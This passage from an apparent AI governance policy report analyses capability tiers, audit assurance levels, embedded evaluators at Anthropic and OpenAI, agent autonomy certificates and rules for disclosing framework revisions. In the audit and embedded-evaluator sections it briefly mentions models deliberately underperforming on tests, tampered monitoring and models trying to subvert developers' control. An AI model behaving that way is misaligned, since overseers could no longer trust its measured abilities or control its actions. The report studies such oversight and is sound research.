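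Levels are easier to defend as triggers for legal duties than as guides to design. Removing them would end disputes over labels such as "Level 2+", but officials would have to judge each system separately, and companies would lobby over those judgements instead.

### What each design prevents and what it costs

| Design feature | Mechanism it blocks | New weakness it creates |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate scales for capability and permission** | Hiding a capable agent behind an approval prompt | Teams may overstate capability to get more permission |
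| **Rating the whole system** | Splitting a product into low-tier parts | Every new tool may require a new assessment |
| **Profile with several scores** | Letting one number stand for everything | Sellers quote the flattering score; buyers may be confused |
| **Maximum score** | Averaging away a serious risk | The top tier fills up, and one disputed score decides the tier |
| **Minimum score** | Claiming a high tier on the strength of one ability | One deliberate failure keeps a system out of a tier |
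| **Expected-harm floor** | Threshold descriptions that outsiders can't compare | Guesses can look like measurements |
| **Fixed test, budget and number of attempts** | Choosing easy conditions after seeing results | Developers can train for the test, and attackers can spend more |
| **Fixed baseline period** | A baseline that rises along with progress | The old period becomes less relevant each year |
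| **Capability or intent** | Declaring a modest purpose for a powerful system | Modest products with ambitious makers may be included |
| **Gradual obligations** | Escaping every duty through a small change | More developers shave their scores, and small errors in measurement matter |
| **No levels at all** | Intermediate labels and notches | Officials decide case by case, with less for outsiders to check |

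## Who assigns the tier and who may change its definition

When the evidence is unclear, a system's tier can depend entirely on who has the burden of proof. METR's main public measurement of the acceleration at Anthropic had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and the threshold was 2. Whoever had the burden of proof would fail, whether outsiders had to show that Anthropic was above the threshold or Anthropic had to show that it was below.

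### Four ways to assign a tier

| Regime | Burden of proof | Access | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-assignment** | Critics must show that the developer chose wrongly | The developer need not give any | Critics can't get the evidence |
| **Self-assignment with audit** | The developer must satisfy an auditor | Internal tests, records and staff | The developer picks, pays or restricts the auditor |
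| **Outside assignment** | The developer must satisfy an outside body before it gets the tier | The system itself, and enough experts to test it | Delay, too few experts, or a developer that never applies |
| **Rebuttable presumption** | The developer must show that a system above a simple trigger belongs lower | A measurement of the trigger; the developer supplies the rest | Developers stop just short of the trigger, or officials can't judge the rebuttal |

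Letting developers assign their own tiers is quick and cheap, and they know their systems best. But anyone who disagrees has to build a case from outside the company. California's new rules let the Department of Motor Vehicles use other evidence to dispute a carmaker's own classification, but officials still have to find that evidence.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is an example of outside assignment. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if its makers intended a feature to let it travel autonomously and the vehicle can do so safely and legally. A manufacturer's statement of intent is therefore not enough to get a vehicle into the upper tier. But a carmaker that prefers to sell driver assistance may be able to stay out of that tier by not applying, so assignment on application works best for tiers that developers want to be in.

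A presumption works better for tiers that companies want to avoid. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can argue that the model is an exception, and the European Commission can reject the argument. Officials need only the compute figure to start the process, and the company, which has the evidence, must produce it. However, companies still have an incentive to stay just below the threshold, and a small office may struggle to assess a long technical rebuttal.

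An outside body also has to keep checking after its first decision. German supervisors approved each bank's risk model before the bank could use it for regulatory purposes, and the banks' risk estimates were still too low.

### When nobody can rule an ability out

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own models a higher tier's safeguards because they couldn't rule out dangerous abilities. As a general rule, this kind of presumption would put every model in the higher tier unless its developer showed that it belonged lower. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better tests, since an inconclusive result would no longer keep a model in the lower tier.

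The rule needs a standard for "ruling out" an ability. If the developer sets that standard, it can run a weak test, find nothing and declare the ability ruled out. A framework could instead require, for example, that testers have the same tools and budget as a likely attacker, and that independent experts then estimate a less than 5% chance that the system has the ability.

Its drawback grows as tests become less able to clear harmless models. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a dangerous ability and the tests clear none of those 10.

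| | Harmless models cleared | Models in the higher tier | Share of that tier that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Useful tests** | 60 of 90 | 40 | 25% |
| **Outdated tests** | 9 of 90 | 91 | 11% |

With outdated tests, a model in the higher tier is barely more likely to be dangerous than a model picked at random. Developers also pay for safeguards on 81 harmless models, which gives them a good argument for weakening the tier's requirements.

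Requiring an estimated probability with every default placement would preserve some of the information that would otherwise be lost and help a regulator decide which models to examine first. If the tier can stop a release, the default could be a hold of fixed length while outsiders run further tests. Without a time limit, a developer could wait indefinitely for evidence that nobody knows how to produce.

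### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety policies | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company hides on purpose |
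| **AAL-2** | Months; $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results; careless practice | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| **AAL-3** | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or several parties |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small secret runs | Completely new ways to evade checks |

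They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for the kinds of gaming described so far. At AAL-1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and check that the model they tested is the one customers get. They would have a good chance of noticing that a developer had run ten benchmarks and reported one, though they might still miss a determined fraud.

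These levels are also tiers, so companies can exploit them. A company could pass three weeks of testing at AAL-1 and advertise only that it had passed an independent audit. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its level, and they want certifications to lapse or drop to a lower level when a company makes a material change, such as to the model or its safety settings. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material.

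Choosing and paying the auditor gives a company further influence. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may expect a favourable report to bring more work. A common benchmark in other industries is that no client should provide more than 10 or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15%, and only a few companies train frontier models. The money could instead come from insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding arrangement because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but their AAL-3 requires the money to come from someone other than the company under audit.

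They would also have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This moves the burden of proof onto the company. But an auditor who needs the company's cooperation next year may hesitate to use the rule. Evaluators are also scarce, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to get independent evaluations only if they can find qualified evaluators.

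Auditors also need something definite to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. An auditor can establish whether a company ran a test it promised, but not whether a risk is "acceptable" if the company has never defined the word.

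### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

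Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with this kind of access and would publish its results. Six METR employees use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (roughly, "Six independent evaluators move in at Anthropic") that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports. Anthropic says some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

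METR had weaker rights when it wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The older terms let Anthropic block the review or redact any of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But an evaluator who knows that a company can block a report may write a milder one, and readers would not know.

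On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors with narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, due to start in early December. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

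OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), allow these redactions to cover the evidence behind a conclusion, but an unfavourable finding is not a sufficient reason for one. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

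Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and will disclose which access requests OpenAI turned down. OpenAI approves the staff who take part. It will also let Transluce examine at least one model that only OpenAI's employees use, but Transluce may not publish results about that model. This restriction matters for capability thresholds because a company's strongest model may cross one while it is still internal. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

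Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks the access falls well short of the September promise. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

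Anthropic's arrangement is also disputed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, shares a research centre with employees of AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The objection about authority is hard to answer, since a bank can't revoke its supervisors' authority.

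The objection about independence is less convincing after November. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's August report, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the acceleration threshold. METR's review may or may not have influenced that decision, but Anthropic made it, and none of the evaluators at either company can assign a tier.

### Certificates for AI agents

The scale that grades agents from L1 to L5 came with a proposal for an outside body to assign the level by issuing autonomy certificates. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent operates at a given level and no higher. The body would run private tests and, if it agreed, issue a certificate for a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Adding a tool could invalidate the certificate, though the body could review small updates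 faster.

To find the level, testers would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated L5. If not, they repeat the tasks while a user answers requests for approval (L4), then while the user also gives advice (L3), and so on until the agent succeeds often enough. The required success rate can change which level the agent gets, so the certifier should set it before seeing the agent.

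Certification would stop a developer from rating an agent at L4 and shipping it with an option to approve everything automatically, if the testers switched that option on. It would be less effective against meaningless approval prompts. An L5 agent with such a prompt would stall in the first round, when nobody is there to click, and succeed in the second, when someone is. The certifier would correctly certify it as L4, even if users clicked without reading. A better test would insert some harmful actions into the agent's proposals and count how many the users reject.

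### What the law requires when a framework changes

Laws in California and the EU now regulate revisions of safety frameworks. Zhu summarises the duties.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Large frontier developers | Companies that sign the Code |
| **Account of a change** | A justification for any material modification | A changelog of how and why the framework changed |
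| **Deadline** | Publication within 30 days | Delivery to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| **Regular review** | | At least every twelve months |

Zhu thinks both call for the wrong document. A company can justify a revision in general terms without identifying each commitment it changed. Companies left 60% of material changes wholly or partly unexplained before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and 67% afterwards. These figures come from only three revisions before and five after, so they don't show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

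Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction in a form readers can check against the text. Under that rule, Microsoft's vague line about its "update cadence" would become something like "Framework reviews: every six months before, at least every twelve months now; weaker." Anthropic's largest revision would have needed 86 entries, which would fill a few pages and take little work for a company that had just rewritten the whole policy.

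Companies would still decide which changes count as material and whether each one tightens or loosens the framework. Some changes do both. Anthropic's July 2026 threshold, for example, sets a stricter baseline for counting progress as doubled but also lets the company act on a forecast. Zhu counted mixed changes as weakenings and flagged them. A legal duty could require the same, so that a company couldn't hide a loosening inside a change that also tightens something.

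A redline shows every change but doesn't always make clear whether a rule became stricter or looser. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the markings left the direction of two of the five material changes unclear. Readers therefore need a list that explains the changes as well as the redline.

Both require the old text to remain available. Zhu found nine cases in which companies replaced a file without giving it a new version label or address, and two of the replacements included material changes. Keeping permanent copies with dates and version numbers would fix this at almost no cost. It would also help auditors, who otherwise treat the current text as the standard and may never notice that it used to be stricter.

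### Testing a revision on old models

A list of changes to a tier's definition shows what was reworded but not how much the changes affect tier assignments. A developer could measure that by applying the old and new definitions to its last few models. If three of the last five were above the old threshold and only one is above the new one, the revision has moved two models down a tier although neither has changed. If all five stay in the same tier, the revision may be the clarification the company says it is, at least for models like those.

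This takes little work when the company has kept its test results, and much more when the new definition needs new tests. It also can't reveal much about a threshold that no model has come near. Zhu similarly asks researchers who grade frameworks to state which version they graded and to grade again after each revision. For instance, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% in 2025, but the company has since rewritten the policy they graded.

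### Delaying a loosening

SB 53 lets a company publish a revision up to 30 days after making it, so a company could relax a rule, release a model under the new rule and explain the change afterwards. A waiting period would require the company to publish first. If a looser rule took effect only 90 days after publication, Anthropic could not have applied its narrower security standard to Claude Opus 4, which it released eight days after changing the standard.

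If the old threshold was badly written, the delay might force a company to hold back a harmless model for three months or pay for safeguards it doesn't need. Early thresholds are often badly written, as Anthropic found with its first autonomy tasks. So tightenings should take effect at once, and an outside body should be able to approve an urgent loosening early if the company shows that the old rule gives wrong results. If companies can't get such an exception within a couple of weeks, the waiting period will mostly punish them for trying to write precise thresholds.

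A waiting period also makes companies less willing to make firm promises, because those promises become harder to relax. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important steps like pausing development. A company that writes only such phrases would never have to wait, because it has no firm promise to loosen. A waiting period therefore works best where a law or a shared standard sets a minimum that companies can't avoid by being vague.

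### Protecting the names of tiers

A company can change what the public thinks a name means without changing the official definition. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets the government reserve words and symbols for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving, and makes it an offence to use them to market others. A second offence covers marketing likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself without anyone monitoring it.

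In the Tesla case, California had to show that the company's names misled people. With a reserved word, the authority only has to show that the seller used it for an unauthorised vehicle. That is much quicker to prove, but sellers can invent words that aren't on the list, such as "Level 2+". The offence of confusing marketing could cover those, though the authority would again have to argue about what buyers understood.

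Reserving a name requires someone to decide which systems qualify for it. Reserving "certified L3 agent" would be practical if an outside body issued certificates and a regulator could check each use against a public register. Reserving "AGI" would not be practical because no authority decides which systems qualify, nor would reserving "agent", which thousands of companies already use for very different products.

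### What penalties add

Under SB 53, a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as one. In the notch model, the upper tier cost a developer $10 million. If a developer has a 20% chance of getting caught in a single violation, the expected fine is at most $0.2 million, so breaking the rule is far cheaper than following it. The fine would have to be $50 million to remove the advantage. Several violations or damage to the company's reputation could raise the cost, but the fine itself would be very small for a large AI company.

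A threat to sales can be more effective, as when Tesla gave up the name "Autopilot" in California. A certifier could similarly withdraw an agent's certificate, which would hurt the developer most if customers or insurers required one.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises also perversely penalizes those that promised something specific. A developer that promised only to test "as appropriate" can hardly break that promise, unlike one that promised to run a named test within 30 days. Penalties are therefore safer when they apply to duties all developers share, such as giving auditors accurate information, keeping old versions public and listing changes truthfully.
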